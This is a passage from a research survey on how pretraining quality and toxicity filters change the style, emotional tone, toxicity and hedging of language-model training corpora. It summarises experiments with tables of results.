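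CuraWeb, with its combined score, is an exception. So are the French-English Gaperon models, which use a classifier for general writing quality alongside FineWeb-Edu.

### Four kinds of quality

"Quality" can mean several things, and Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *QuRating*, tested four of them separately. They showed GPT-3.5 pairs of texts and asked which one had:

- a more polished and beautiful writing style
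- more facts and trivia
- more educational value
- greater demands on the reader's expertise

The researchers made 250,000 comparisons for each question and trained a smaller model to turn them into ratings, much as Askell and colleagues trained preference models on pairs of Reddit comments. Comparing pairs seems to work better than rating pages one at a time, as FineWeb-Edu does. The researchers ranked ten documents for style themselves, and GPT-3.5's pairwise choices had a rank correlation of 0.79 with their ranking, compared with 0.61 for its individual ratings.

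They then sampled documents with weights proportional to e^(s/2), where s is a document's rating, scaled to a standard deviation of 1. At each draw, a document one standard deviation above average was 1.65 times as likely to be chosen as an average one. They trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on each selection. To see whose writing each rating favoured, they took a 10% sample of the personal and company websites that Lucy and colleagues had collected.

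| Criterion | Average accuracy on ten tasks | An occupation or role kept often | One kept rarely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 44.9% | – | – |
| Writing style | 45.0% | Art therapist, 17% | YouTuber, 8% |
| Facts and trivia | 46.2% | Postdoctoral fellow, 19% | Manicurist, 6% |
| Educational value | 46.7% | Pathologist, 18% | Band, 6% |
| Required expertise | 46.0% | Postdoctoral fellow, 22% | "Mommy", 6% |

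Selecting for good style barely improved accuracy, so a developer who chooses filters by benchmark results has little reason to favour good prose and a strong reason to favour teaching material. Any change in tone would be a side effect of that choice. However, models trained on documents that scored *low* for facts or expertise did better on all three tests of common sense, so models seem to learn something from everyday writing that they don't learn from expert writing.

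Some pages with high educational ratings were about schools or universities but taught nothing. When the researchers kept only the top-rated documents instead of sampling, the gaps between occupations grew much larger.

### The same facts in a different style

Textbook subjects and textbook prose usually occur together, so a page's score alone can't show which one raised it. To separate them, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had the language model Qwen 2.5 72B rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia. They told it to keep every fact, add none and stay within 10% of the original length, then scored both versions.

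| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 |
| Nemotron-CC, first version | 1.17 | 1.60 |
| Nemotron-CC, second version | 1.18 | 1.59 |

FineWeb-Edu's classifier gave the rewritten pages higher average scores in all 26 subject areas. An increase of only 0.3 points lifted about 6% of pages from a score of 2 or less to the cutoff of 3, which is a large share for a filter that keeps about 9% of its pool.

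The score of one page, a review of a chocolate and rose tea, increased from 0.52 to 2.76. The original reviewer called it one of the most perfect cups they'd had, while the rewritten version attributes this opinion to "a user". A chatty invitation to reply to a haiku, which included "lol", went from −0.04 to 1.79 even though the haiku stayed the same. A description of a lesson on binary code, which was already impersonal, scored 4.17 before and 4.15 after. These are only a few examples, but the two pages that gained most lost their first-person voice. Gururangan and colleagues found a similar penalty for first- and second-person pronouns in their copy of GPT-3's classifier.

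The experiment is good evidence that style affects the score when the facts stay nearly the same. It doesn't show which part of the style matters, because the rewriting removed slang, mistakes and first-person pronouns and added headings all at once. It also replaced human prose with a language model's, and a classifier trained on another language model's ratings might score such prose higher whatever its style. Rewriting the pages in a chatty style as well would help to settle whether it does.

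Part of the problem may come from Llama 3.1 70B's ratings. Three people rated each of 100 pages using the same instructions, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's. However, the researchers had picked pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap on ordinary pages could be smaller.

### What happens to blogs and comments

In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) measured which kinds of pages the two filters keep. They sorted 200 billion tokens of cleaned web text into 24 topics and 24 formats, then looked at the 30 billion tokens that each filter scored highest.

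| Format | Share before filtering | FineWeb-Edu's selection | DCLM's selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Comment sections and forums | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| User reviews | 1.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Stories, poems and lyrics | 1.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| Interviews and other transcripts | 2.5% | 1.7% | 5.1% |
| Essays, memoirs and long reads | 6.6% | 13.7% | 11.0% |
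| Knowledge articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 9.7% | 4.9% |
| News articles | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Product pages | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |

Blogs, comments and reviews together fall from 33% of the text to 21% under FineWeb-Edu's filter but rise to 40% under DCLM's. The share of knowledge articles, which the researchers define partly by their "objective and neutral style", more than quadruples under FineWeb-Edu's filter. Since each selection keeps 15% of all the text, FineWeb-Edu's filter keeps about 63% of knowledge-article text, 11% of personal-blog text and less than 2% of user-review text.

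DCLM's increase in comments makes sense because ELI5 posts are forum comments. The near-tripling of stories and poems is harder to explain, but OpenHermes may contain some creative writing, since people often ask chatbots for it.

The two filters also favor different topics. FineWeb-Edu's filter cuts pages about family, friends and relationships from 4.8% to 1.3% and entertainment from 8.1% to 1.6%, while raising science and technology from 4.1% to 15.8%. DCLM's filter hardly changes the shares of relationships and entertainment, but raises politics from 7.9% to 12.4%.

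FineWeb-Edu's filter may well make a model's default tone more impersonal, and DCLM's may well make it more conversational. This is an inference from the formats, since the researchers didn't measure the tone of the pages or of any model's output. Both filters still leave a lot of personal writing in the data. If blogs made up 16% of the full FineWeb-Edu corpus, they would account for about 200 billion tokens.

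### How much comes from the mix alone

Changing the mix of topics and formats doesn't change the tone of a typical blog post, but selecting unusual blog posts may. To separate the two effects, *Organize the Web* copied each filter's mix of topics and formats but chose pages at random within that mix, then trained models with about 1.4 billion parameters on the resulting data.

| Training text | Average accuracy on nine tasks | Perplexity on held-out text from the original corpus |
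|---|---|---|
| No quality filter | 51.6% | 12.1 |
| FineWeb-Edu's filter | 54.2% | 14.7 |
| FineWeb-Edu's mix, random pages | 53.8% | 12.9 |
| DCLM's filter | 55.1% | 14.0 |
| DCLM's mix, random pages | 52.8% | 12.5 |

Copying only the mix of topics and formats reproduces 84% of FineWeb-Edu's gain in accuracy, but only 35% of DCLM's. For FineWeb-Edu, copying topics alone reproduces 29% of the gain and copying formats alone 33%, so both are needed to reach 84%.

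FineWeb-Edu's mix of topics and formats accounts for less of its effect on perplexity, whose logarithm is the model's loss per token, than of its benchmark gain. The full filter raises the loss on ordinary web text by 0.19, while the mix alone raises it by 0.06, about a third as much. Most of the change in the text therefore comes from which pages the filter picks within each topic and format, so the blogs that remain in FineWeb-Edu probably aren't typical blogs. For DCLM, the mix accounts for only about 22% of the increase in loss. Some of the rest could come from missing boilerplate instead of missing tones, but a developer could evidently get most of FineWeb-Edu's benchmark gain with a much milder change to the text by matching only its mix.

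One of the nine benchmarks, Social IQa, asks about everyday social situations, such as how someone would feel after an argument. The unfiltered model got 49.9% of the questions right, the FineWeb-Edu model 47.9% and the DCLM model 50.7%. The FineWeb-Edu model's lower score fits the idea that its filter removes writing about people's lives, but the differences are too small to rely on. On a test of 2,000 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.1 points, not counting variation between training runs. Another model in the same study scored 47.8%, even though its training mix had slightly more pages about social life than the unfiltered corpus.

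### Removing bad text

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, found only partial support for the idea, suggested by DCLM's results, that a filter works by finding web pages that resemble its good examples. They trained models with 350 million parameters on increasingly strict selections from a web corpus, using several sets of good examples. Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on easy science questions, but it often made the models worse at predicting the good examples themselves. With two of the sets, a strict filter produced a model that predicted the examples less well than a model trained on unfiltered text.

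This happens because the score, like that of GPT-3's filter, reflects how many times more common a kind of page is in the reference corpus than on the web. Suppose one kind of page makes up 2% of the reference corpus and 1% of the web, and another makes up 0.1% of the corpus and 0.001% of the web. The ratios are 2 and 100, so a strict filter may keep only the second kind, even though the first is 20 times as common in the reference corpus. Nait Saada and colleagues confirmed this by dividing one reference corpus into tenths by score. As they tightened the filter, the loss on the top tenth kept falling while the loss on the bottom tenth rose sharply.

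A strict filter therefore selects for whatever distinguishes the reference texts from web text. If the reference texts are chatbot answers, phrases found mainly in chatbot answers should count for more than plain prose that is also common elsewhere. No one has measured how much this affects DCLM's tone.

Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that quality filters help mainly by removing bad text, and that looking for a tiny "golden" subset is a mistake. In one test, models trained on documents with middling scores predicted the top 5% better than models trained on that top 5%. If they are right, developers could filter more gently, with smaller side effects. But removing bad text can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy in their own tests mostly kept improving at strict settings, and DCLM's model scored 2.3 points higher when the filter kept 10% instead of 20%.

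They also found a bias towards short documents. One of their reference sets, OpenOrca, consists of answers generated by GPT models, which are shorter than most web pages, so the classifier learned to treat shortness as a sign of quality. Requiring longer examples from OpenOrca didn't remove the bias until they also shortened the ordinary web examples. A classifier trained on KnowledgePile, a collection of knowledge-rich web text, had no such bias, and the copy of GPT-3's classifier gave *longer* articles higher scores. The effect of length thus depends on the training examples, and it matters for tone because comments and personal posts tend to be short.

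### Text that looks like an exam

*GAPERON* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which several classifiers ranked 99,965 ordinary web pages mixed with 35 benchmark questions and their answers. The DCLM classifier placed all of these questions that came from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, in its top 5%. The FineWeb-Edu classifier also ranked the benchmark questions highly, but the classifier built for the paper's own Gaperon models did not.

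The sample is small, but the result is what we would expect from the training examples. A question followed by a direct answer and brief reasoning resembles both a chatbot conversation and a school exercise. If a filter keeps all such text but only 10% of the corpus overall, that text makes up ten times as large a share of what remains. The kept corpus would then contain a higher proportion of prose that states one correct answer without further discussion.

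The result also casts some doubt on the benchmark gains, because test questions leak onto the web. Godey and colleagues found exact matches for 24% of MMLU questions in Olmo 2's training data, compared with 1% in the first Olmo's. Some matches are false positives, since phrases such as "Which of the following statements is true?" appear in many places.

Gaperon's classifier rates accuracy, clarity, coherence, grammar, depth and general usefulness. An early Gaperon version tended to score higher than its competitors when a language model rated how well each continued a passage, although Gaperon did worse on benchmarks. These models differed in much more than their filters. In a smaller comparison where only the data changed, the two best benchmark results came from FineWeb-Edu and the 10% of pages that Gaperon's classifier rated highest. A developer may therefore be able to filter for general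 writing quality without losing much accuracy, at least in small models.

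## Emotional register

People who call a text "emotional" may mean that it is positive or negative, intense, hostile or informal. A text can have one of these qualities without the others, and filters differ in which they remove. The example sentences below are invented, and each represents a page of similar writing. The last column is inferred from how the filters work.

| Sentence | Sentiment | Intensity | Hostility | Informality | Filter most likely to remove it |
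|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "My father died on Tuesday and I cannot stop shaking." | Negative | High | None | Low | Educational-value classifier |
| "People of that religion are unfit for public office." | Negative | Low | High | Low | Toxicity classifier |
| "Holy shit, this soup is amazing!" | Positive | High | None | High | Blocklist of swear words |
| "yeah the bus was kinda late again" | Slightly negative | Low | None | High | Perplexity filter based on Wikipedia |
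| "The treaty brought forty years of peace." | Positive | Low | None | Low | Probably none |

A vote threshold is harder to place, since highly upvoted Reddit comments are often funny but less often supportive.

Toxicity scores mix hostility with informality. The most widely used ones come from the Perspective API, a scoring service run by Google's Jigsaw unit, which treats profanity as toxic, along with insults, threats and attacks on people's identity. A friendly compliment that contains a swear word could therefore be labeled toxic, as could a death threat.

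### Quality filters, toxicity filters and toxic output

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) reports the main experiment on filters and hostile output. The researchers trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on different versions of two corpora, the Pile and a cleaned web crawl called C4. Their quality classifier, which Google had used for PaLM and GLaM, scores pages from 0 to 1 by how closely they resemble Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites, with 0 for the closest match. They removed pages that scored above a threshold, and did the same with Perspective's toxicity scores. They also tried inverse filters, which remove the highest-quality or the least toxic pages.

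The toxicity tests used the base models, with no further training. Each model wrote 25 continuations for each prompt, and Perspective scored them. The third column below gives the share of non-toxic prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation. The combined score averages the percentage changes on three tests: this one, the same test with toxic prompts, and one with prompts about gender, race and religion. The last column shows how well the models answered questions after some training on question answering, relative to the unfiltered model.

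| Text removed from C4 | Share kept | Toxic output, non-toxic prompts | Change in combined toxicity | Change in question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 41.8% | – | – |
| Quality score above 0.975 | 91% | 46.0% | +7.3% | +2.5% |
| Quality score above 0.95 | 84% | 44.0% | +10.4% | +1.0% |
| Quality score above 0.9 | 73% | 44.8% | +11.1% | +1.2% |
| Quality score above 0.7 | 46% | 44.7% | +9.6% | +0.7% |
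| *Highest* quality (below 0.5) | 73% | 44.3% | +9.7% | −3.1% |
| Toxicity above 0.95 | 98% | 41.9% | 0.0% | +0.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.9 | 95% | 40.3% | −9.0% | −0.7% |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 86% | 34.8% | −23.8% | −1.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 76% | 30.0% | −35.0% | −2.0% |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | 19.8% | −52.1% | −2.7% |
| *Least* toxic (below 0.06) | 92% | 49.6% | +15.6% | +1.7% |

Removing toxic pages made the models much less toxic but slightly worse at answering questions. Removing low-quality pages made them slightly better at answering questions but more toxic.

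Longpre and colleagues note that toxicity filtering may have hurt question answering simply by leaving less text to train on. That probably isn't the full explanation, because the strictest quality filter removed even more text and still improved the average score. Toxicity filtering also made models worse at recognising toxic text, which content moderation requires. After training on that task, the model from the most strictly filtered corpus did 5.2% worse than the unfiltered one. The inverse toxicity filter, which removes the least toxic text, produced the best results.

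The drop in toxic output is large and grows steadily as the filter gets stricter. Some of the drop is circular, because Perspective both filtered the training text and scored the output. A blocklist of offensive words, which doesn't depend on Perspective, gives a fairer estimate. It removed 21% of C4 and lowered combined toxicity by 25.6%, while Perspective's 0.5 threshold removed 24% and lowered toxicity by 35%. On the Pile, the strictest Perspective threshold lowered toxicity by 31%, so the result holds for both corpora but varies in size.

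The increase from quality filtering is less certain. The researchers trained each model only once, and their results for unfiltered C4 differ between the two sets of experiments. On the prompts about gender, race and religion, the rate of toxic continuations is 3.4% in one set and 3.9% in the other. The researchers compared the quality-filtered models with the lower figure. Against the higher one, the increases in combined toxicity would be about 3 to 6% instead of 7 to 11%. Toxicity also doesn't rise steadily as the filter gets stricter. The mildest filter raised it least, but the strictest filter raised it less than the two in between.

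Even at face value, the increase would be hard to notice in ordinary use. If every non-toxic prompt carried the same risk, the unfiltered model's 41.8% would mean that about 2.1% of individual continuations were toxic, and the quality-filtered model's 44.8% would mean about 2.4%. The experiment is good evidence that this kind of quality filter doesn't make a model politer, but weaker evidence that it makes a model ruder. The experiment also doesn't distinguish swearing from anger.

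### Why quality filtering might raise toxicity

According to the Price equation, a filter raises a corpus's average toxicity if toxic pages are more likely than others to pass. Quality filters plausibly do this, because in both C4 and the Pile, highly toxic documents had higher quality scores than documents with low toxicity.

The clearest case is books, which had high quality scores in the Pile despite containing more profanity and sexual content than its other sources. Novels are well edited, but they also depict quarrels, murders and sex. When Longpre and colleagues trained a model on the Pile without its books, which make up 7% of the data, combined toxicity fell by 6.2%. Removing the Common Crawl pages, 27% of the data, lowered it by only 2.1%. C4 has no separate collection of books, so the same explanation would have to rely on web pages that resemble books, such as online fiction.

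More recent web text shows a similar link. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) ran two quality classifiers on sentences from a 2024 crawl that mention well-known people. The classifier based on Wikipedia kept 85% of all the sentences, but at least 90% of those that a blocklist or toxicity classifier had flagged as harmful. The one based on OpenWebText, a replica of GPT-2's training data, kept 55% of all the sentences and 69% of the harmful ones, so harmful sentences would be about a quarter more common after this filter than before it. The study didn't train any models, so it supports the explanation for Longpre's result without repeating the experiment.

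However, removing the 27% of C4 with the highest quality scores also raised combined toxicity, by 9.7%, almost as much as removing the 27% with the lowest scores. If toxicity simply rose with quality, this inverse filter should have lowered it. Longpre and colleagues conclude that a single quality score isn't enough to explain the behaviour.

Toxic text may be most common in the middle of the quality scale. Suppose that 2% of the lowest-scoring quarter of a pool is toxic, 6% of the middle half and 3% of the top quarter. Overall, 4.25% of the pool is toxic. Removing the bottom quarter raises that to 5%, and removing the top quarter instead raises it to 4.7%.

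Results from the Pile offer some support for this idea. Wikipedia had the highest quality scores and half the average profanity, and leaving it out raised combined toxicity by 4.2%, even though it makes up only 2% of the data. Academic papers, biomedical papers and code scored low on quality and presumably contain few insults, but leaving out any one of them changed toxicity by 1.2% or less, and not always upwards. So there is decent evidence that encyclopedic text makes a model less toxic, but little evidence that low-scoring technical text does.

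### What offence filters remove besides offence

C4's original blocklist removed every page that contained even one entry from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues published versions of the corpus with and without this step. The blocklist removed 8% of the pages (from 395 million to 365 million) but 21% of the tokens (from 198 billion to 156 billion). The removed pages must therefore have averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for those it kept.

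A rule that removes any document containing a listed word will remove long documents more often than short ones. If one word in 10,000 is on the list and such words are scattered at random, a 400-word page has a 4% chance of removal and a 5,000-word page has a 39% chance. The rule would remove a long memoir in which someone swears once but keep a short, vicious insult that contains no listed word.

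Dodge and colleagues also found that the blocklist disproportionately removed text in African American English and text about LGBTQ+ identities. A word that is an insult in one setting can be a plain description or a friendly joke in another, and a blocklist filters out all of these uses. The filter may therefore remove some groups' affectionate and humorous writing along with abuse of those groups, though this is an inference from the kinds of text it removed.

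Stranisci and Hardmeier measured whose names filters remove. They used a database of 10.8 million entries to identify people in the sentences they studied, then grouped those people by gender and by Western or post-colonial origin.

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Profanity classifier used for the Pile | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
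| Quality classifier based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Quality classifier based on OpenWebText | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The blocklist and the profanity classifier removed a larger share of the mentions of women, and the quality classifiers removed a larger share of the mentions of men. The blocklist's most frequent matches were mainly sexual words. Across the blocklists and toxicity classifiers, the Western women who lost the most mentions were pornographic actors. A developer may want to remove those mentions, but doing so still makes women rarer in the corpus. The study covers only people well known enough to be in the database, so it can't show how the filters affect ordinary people's writing about themselves.

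Filters for offensive text also differ in what they flag. The classifier used for the Pile flagged only 36% of the sentences flagged by a classifier used for the Dolma corpus. A second blocklist, based on a database of hate speech, often matched the phrases "married to" and "of white". Filtering could therefore have removed quite different text from two corpora that are both described as "filtered for toxicity".

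There is still a case for removing toxic sentences. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, trained small models on a corpus of 100 million words and tested whether they preferred stereotyped sentences to ones that went against the stereotype. Removing toxic sentences from the corpus significantly reduced this preference and slightly harmed the models' grasp of language. Removing the same number of non-toxic sentences harmed their grasp of language by a similar amount but reduced the stereotyping less. The researchers also had a large language model rewrite the toxic sentences politely, which preserved more of the text but reduced stereotyping surprisingly little. They suspect the rewriting introduced the larger model's own style and biases.

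### Adding hostile text on purpose

A model that has seen almost no hostile text may be harder to steer away from hostility later. Li, Chen and colleagues tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) by training versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about one billion parameters, on C4 plus text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. They kept the amount of C4 constant, varied the proportion of 4chan text from 0 to 25%, and trained two models on each mixture.

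They then tried four ways of making the models less toxic: a prompt asking for respectful output; supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers; direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains it to favour better answers over worse ones; and steering, which shifts some of the model's internal numerical values away from toxicity while it writes. The table gives average toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100 for two sets of prompts. ToxiGen's prompts are about demographic groups, and RealToxicityPrompts consists of unfinished sentences likely to provoke toxic endings.

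| Treatment | ToxiGen, C4 only | ToxiGen, with 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, C4 only | RealToxicityPrompts, with 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 50 | 31 | 46 |
| Prompt asking for respect | 32 | 29 | 31 | 25 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39 | 38 | 28 | 26 |
| DPO | 39 | 27 | 30 | 13 |
| Weak steering | 36 | 16 | 25 | 20 |
| Strong steering | 20 | 3 | 13 | 7 |

Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan was clearly more toxic than the model trained only on C4, as Longpre's results would suggest. After any of the treatments it was less toxic, although the difference was tiny with supervised fine-tuning. Steering seemed to work best with about 10% 4chan data; above that, toxicity after steering began to rise again.

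The researchers' explanation concerns how a model stores concepts. Each concept corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of the model's internal values. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap, and pushing against one concept also disturbs others. They measure the overlap for concept i as

E_i = max |v_i · v_j| over all other concepts j

where each v is a direction of length 1. The result is 0 if the concept is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. In a toy model with 12 patterns and only 4 dimensions, patterns that were rare in the training data overlapped more with others, and adding examples of them reduced the overlap. In the full-size models, simple classifiers that read the internal values recognised toxic text about one percentage point more accurately after training with 25% 4chan text. That is a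 small difference, but the accuracy rose most in the parts of the model that were already best at the task, which are the parts that steering uses.

The benefit is smaller after accounting for the damage that steering does. Strong steering made the 4chan model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary web text, with a loss of 3.23 compared with 2.88 for the strongly steered C4 model. Medium steering gave the 4chan model a loss of 2.85, so it is fairer to compare that version with the strongly steered C4 model. In that comparison, the 4chan model was less toxic on ToxiGen (8 against 20) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14 against 13).

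4chan also has a very distinctive style, which may make its hostility easy for a model to separate from other text, and therefore easy to suppress. The hostility that a normal filter removes is scattered across novels, news comments and arguments between relatives, and keeping that text might not help as much. The experiment still shows that a base model's default hostility can be a poor guide to how hostile the finished assistant will be.

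### Training on news, opinion and stories

Filters also change a model's emotional tone by changing which registers it is trained on, since a product review usually expresses more feeling than a manual. In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) trained separate models on single registers of English web text and averaged each model's scores across nine benchmarks. Each model had 1.71 billion parameters and was trained on up to 100 billion tokens.

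| Register | Average result | Relative strengths |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, such as recipes | Among the best | Physical reasoning, completing sentences |
| Opinion, such as reviews, opinion blogs and sermons | Fourth best | Social situations, everyday knowledge |
| Narrative, such as blogs and news | Middling | Social situations, working out whom a pronoun refers to |
| News alone | Among the worst | Academic knowledge, pronouns |

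A model trained on a natural mixture of registers scored higher than almost all of the models trained on a single register, but the best results came from mixtures of selected registers. Adding opinion to a mixture of instructions and descriptions greatly raised the average score, to above that of a model trained on FineWeb. Also adding narrative made little difference, while adding forum discussions and transcripts of speech lowered the scores. Myntti and colleagues point out that those additions also reduced the share of the more useful registers, so forum text may not be harmful in itself.

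The poor result for news raises doubts about filters that use news sites as examples of good text, as GPT-2's and GPT-3's in effect did. FineWeb-Edu's filter removes nearly all user reviews, but the good result for opinion suggests that developers can get good benchmark scores without removing evaluative, personal writing. The benchmarks are multiple-choice, so the experiment doesn't show how each register affects a model's default tone.

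### Joy, sadness and anger

None of these training experiments counted expressions of joy, sadness or anger in what the models wrote. The idea that filters make models blander or more cheerful is therefore an inference from toxicity scores and the kinds of pages that filters keep.

Predicting a blander tone is also different from predicting a more cheerful one. Suppose 20% of the pages in a pool are positive, 65% are neutral and 15% are negative, and a third of the negative pages are hostile. A toxicity filter removes 80% of the hostile pages and nothing else. An educational filter keeps 12% of neutral pages and 5% of all others.

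| Corpus | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Positive pages per negative page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pool | 20% | 65% | 15% | 1.3 |
| After the toxicity filter | 21% | 68% | 11% | 1.8 |
| After the educational filter | 10% | 82% | 8% | 1.3 |
| After both | 11% | 83% | 6% | 1.8 |

In this example, the toxicity filter mainly makes the corpus more cheerful and the educational filter only makes it blander, so a developer has to use both to get a corpus that is flat and mildly upbeat. Real filters could behave differently. For example, DCLM's classifier, which keeps more comments and stories, might make a corpus livelier.

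It would not be hard to replace these invented numbers with real measurements. Trhlik and colleagues used the NRC Emotion Lexicon, which links words to emotions, to calculate how often words for joy, sadness, fear, surprise, anger and disgust appear in a corpus. They compared their small training corpus, which includes children's books, subtitles and speech to children, with a reconstruction of the Wikipedia pages and books that Google used to train BERT. The small corpus was slightly more emotional, particularly in joy and surprise. It was also more toxic, with 3.1% of its sentences flagged compared with 1.0%, and more negative on most of the sensitive topics they checked. A corpus can therefore be both more joyful and more toxic than another, so a toxicity score can't replace a measure of emotion. The study compared two different collections, but the same count would work on a single collection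 before and after filtering.

Such a comparison would need pages from the same crawl. Longpre and colleagues built versions of C4 from crawls up to 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, and found that the later versions were slightly less toxic and more positive. A recent model could therefore sound more cheerful than an older one even if their developers used the same filters.

There is some evidence that a model picks up sentiment from its training corpus, at least about particular subjects. Dodge and colleagues gave a question-answering model 294,000 questions that each mentioned people of two ethnicities. The questions asked which of them had some good or bad quality, without giving any relevant information. The model's answers tended to favour "Jewish" and disfavour "Arab", and the text in C4 is also more positive about the first group than the second. The questions covered 15 ethnicities, but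 the match with C4 is based on only these two, and it concerns attitudes to a subject more than general mood.

Ren, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Mirror Cognitive Language Processing?*, compared the internal representations of 23 language models with brain scans of five people who had read the same words. The match was closer for ten positive words, such as "charming" and "laugh", than for ten negative ones, such as "war" and "liar". The researchers suggest that toxicity filtering may explain this by leaving more positive text for models to learn from.

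That is only a hypothesis. With ten words in each group, the difference could come from something other than sentiment, such as how concrete the words are or how consistently people's brains respond to them. None of the comparisons used two models that differed only in their filters. Repeating the test on pairs of models like Longpre's, one trained on filtered text and one on unfiltered text, would show whether filtering contributes to the difference.

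## Certainty

Certainty can mean how sure a text sounds, as shown by hedges ("perhaps") and boosters ("clearly"), or how often its claims are true. For a model, it can also mean calibration, which is how well confidence matches accuracy. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 answers with 80% confidence, about 80 of them are right. Researchers can take the model's confidence from the words or percentage in its output, or from the probability it assigns to its answer.

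A filter can change how sure a text sounds without affecting accuracy or calibration. Suppose a pool contains 1,000 answers to quiz questions, 800 of them right. Three hundred of the answers begin with "I think", and those are right as often as the rest. A filter that keeps every plain answer and a third of the hedged ones reduces the share of hedged answers from 30% to 12.5%, but 80% of the remaining answers are still right. A model trained on them would hedge less, but nothing in the filtering would make its answers better or worse, or change the probabilities it assigns to them.

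In practice, people probably hedge more when they are wrong. If only 60% of the hedged answers were right, the same filter would raise the corpus's accuracy from 80% to 85%. But it would also remove many of the examples from which a model could learn to hedge when an answer is doubtful.

### What hedge counts miss

Hedge counts are a rough measure of how sure a text sounds. *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications* (2021) compared the number of hedges in sentences about scientific findings with ratings of how certain the sentences were, and found a correlation of only 0.55. A sentence that calls for more research into whether a link is causal can express a lot of doubt without a hedge.

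Text with neither hedges nor boosters also sounds confident. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 people the beginnings of an AI system's answers to hard questions about capital cities and asked whether they would rely on each answer or look it up. People relied on plain openings such as "The answer is" nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on openings with boosters. When the opening contained a hedge, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. A filter that removes hedges can therefore make a model sound more confident even if it adds no boosters.

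### Do filters favour assertive prose?

Filters that select for resemblance to Wikipedia or for educational value should make a corpus more assertive, because encyclopedias and instructions state facts without "I think", while people hedge in the first person on forums and in personal writing. In one experiment, pages scored higher after a language model rewrote them in Wikipedia's style, which fits this argument.

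Counts of uncertain sentences offer it little support. *Hedge detection as a lens on framing in the GMO debates* (2012) gives these figures:

| Text | Sentences expressing uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Biomedical papers | 17% |
| Wikipedia | 23% |
| Scientific articles on genetically modified organisms (75 sentences) | 20% |
| Press articles on the same subject (78 sentences) | 28% |

The difference between the two small samples isn't statistically significant. The Wikipedia figure may also be too high, because the people who assembled that sample seem to have used tags that Wikipedia's editors attach to vague wording. But according to *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026), hedging is standard in academic writing, though it varies by field and by section of the article, and one study found that it has declined over time. None of these counts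 covers forums or blogs, so they can't show how much more people hedge there.

Whether a filter raises or lowers hedging depends on those missing numbers. FineWeb-Edu's filter makes comments and personal blogs rarer, but academic writing and knowledge articles much more common. Suppose that 25% of sentences in comments contain a hedge, 20% in academic writing, 15% in blogs and 10% in everything else apart from knowledge articles. If the figure for knowledge articles is 5%, the format shares in *Organize the Web* imply that the filter lowers the overall rate from 12.5% to 11.7%. If it is 23%, as in the Wikipedia sample, the filter raises the overall rate from 13.1% to 14.4%.

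The change is small in both cases, partly because conversation makes up little of the web. A classifier used in *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) labelled 6.5% of the English data as interactive discussion and 5.4% as opinion, compared with 27.1% as informative description. The type of hedge could change more than the amount, with "may" and "suggests" replacing "I think". The calculation assumes that the filter picks typical pages within each format, and hedging could fall further if it picks unusually assertive ones.

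### Questions, answers and votes

People on forums don't always sound more certain when they know more. In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) counted expressions of certainty and doubt in the Stack Exchange section of the Pile.

| Phrases | Uses per million words in questions | Uses per million words in answers |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty, such as "I'm sure" and "It must be" | 280 | 104 |
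| Doubt, such as "It could be" and "Maybe it's" | 222 | 436 |

People asking for help used more expressions of certainty than the people answering them. In a sample of posts the researchers read, askers often used "I'm sure" to admit ignorance, as in "I'm sure it's a simple error". People answering often used "I think" to give instructions politely.

If questions and answers contained equal numbers of words, keeping only the answers would make the phrases of doubt a third more common and those of certainty almost half as common. A filter that favours explanations, as DCLM's does, could therefore make this kind of text more hesitant. But the count covers only a few phrases on one network of sites, and norms of politeness may differ elsewhere.

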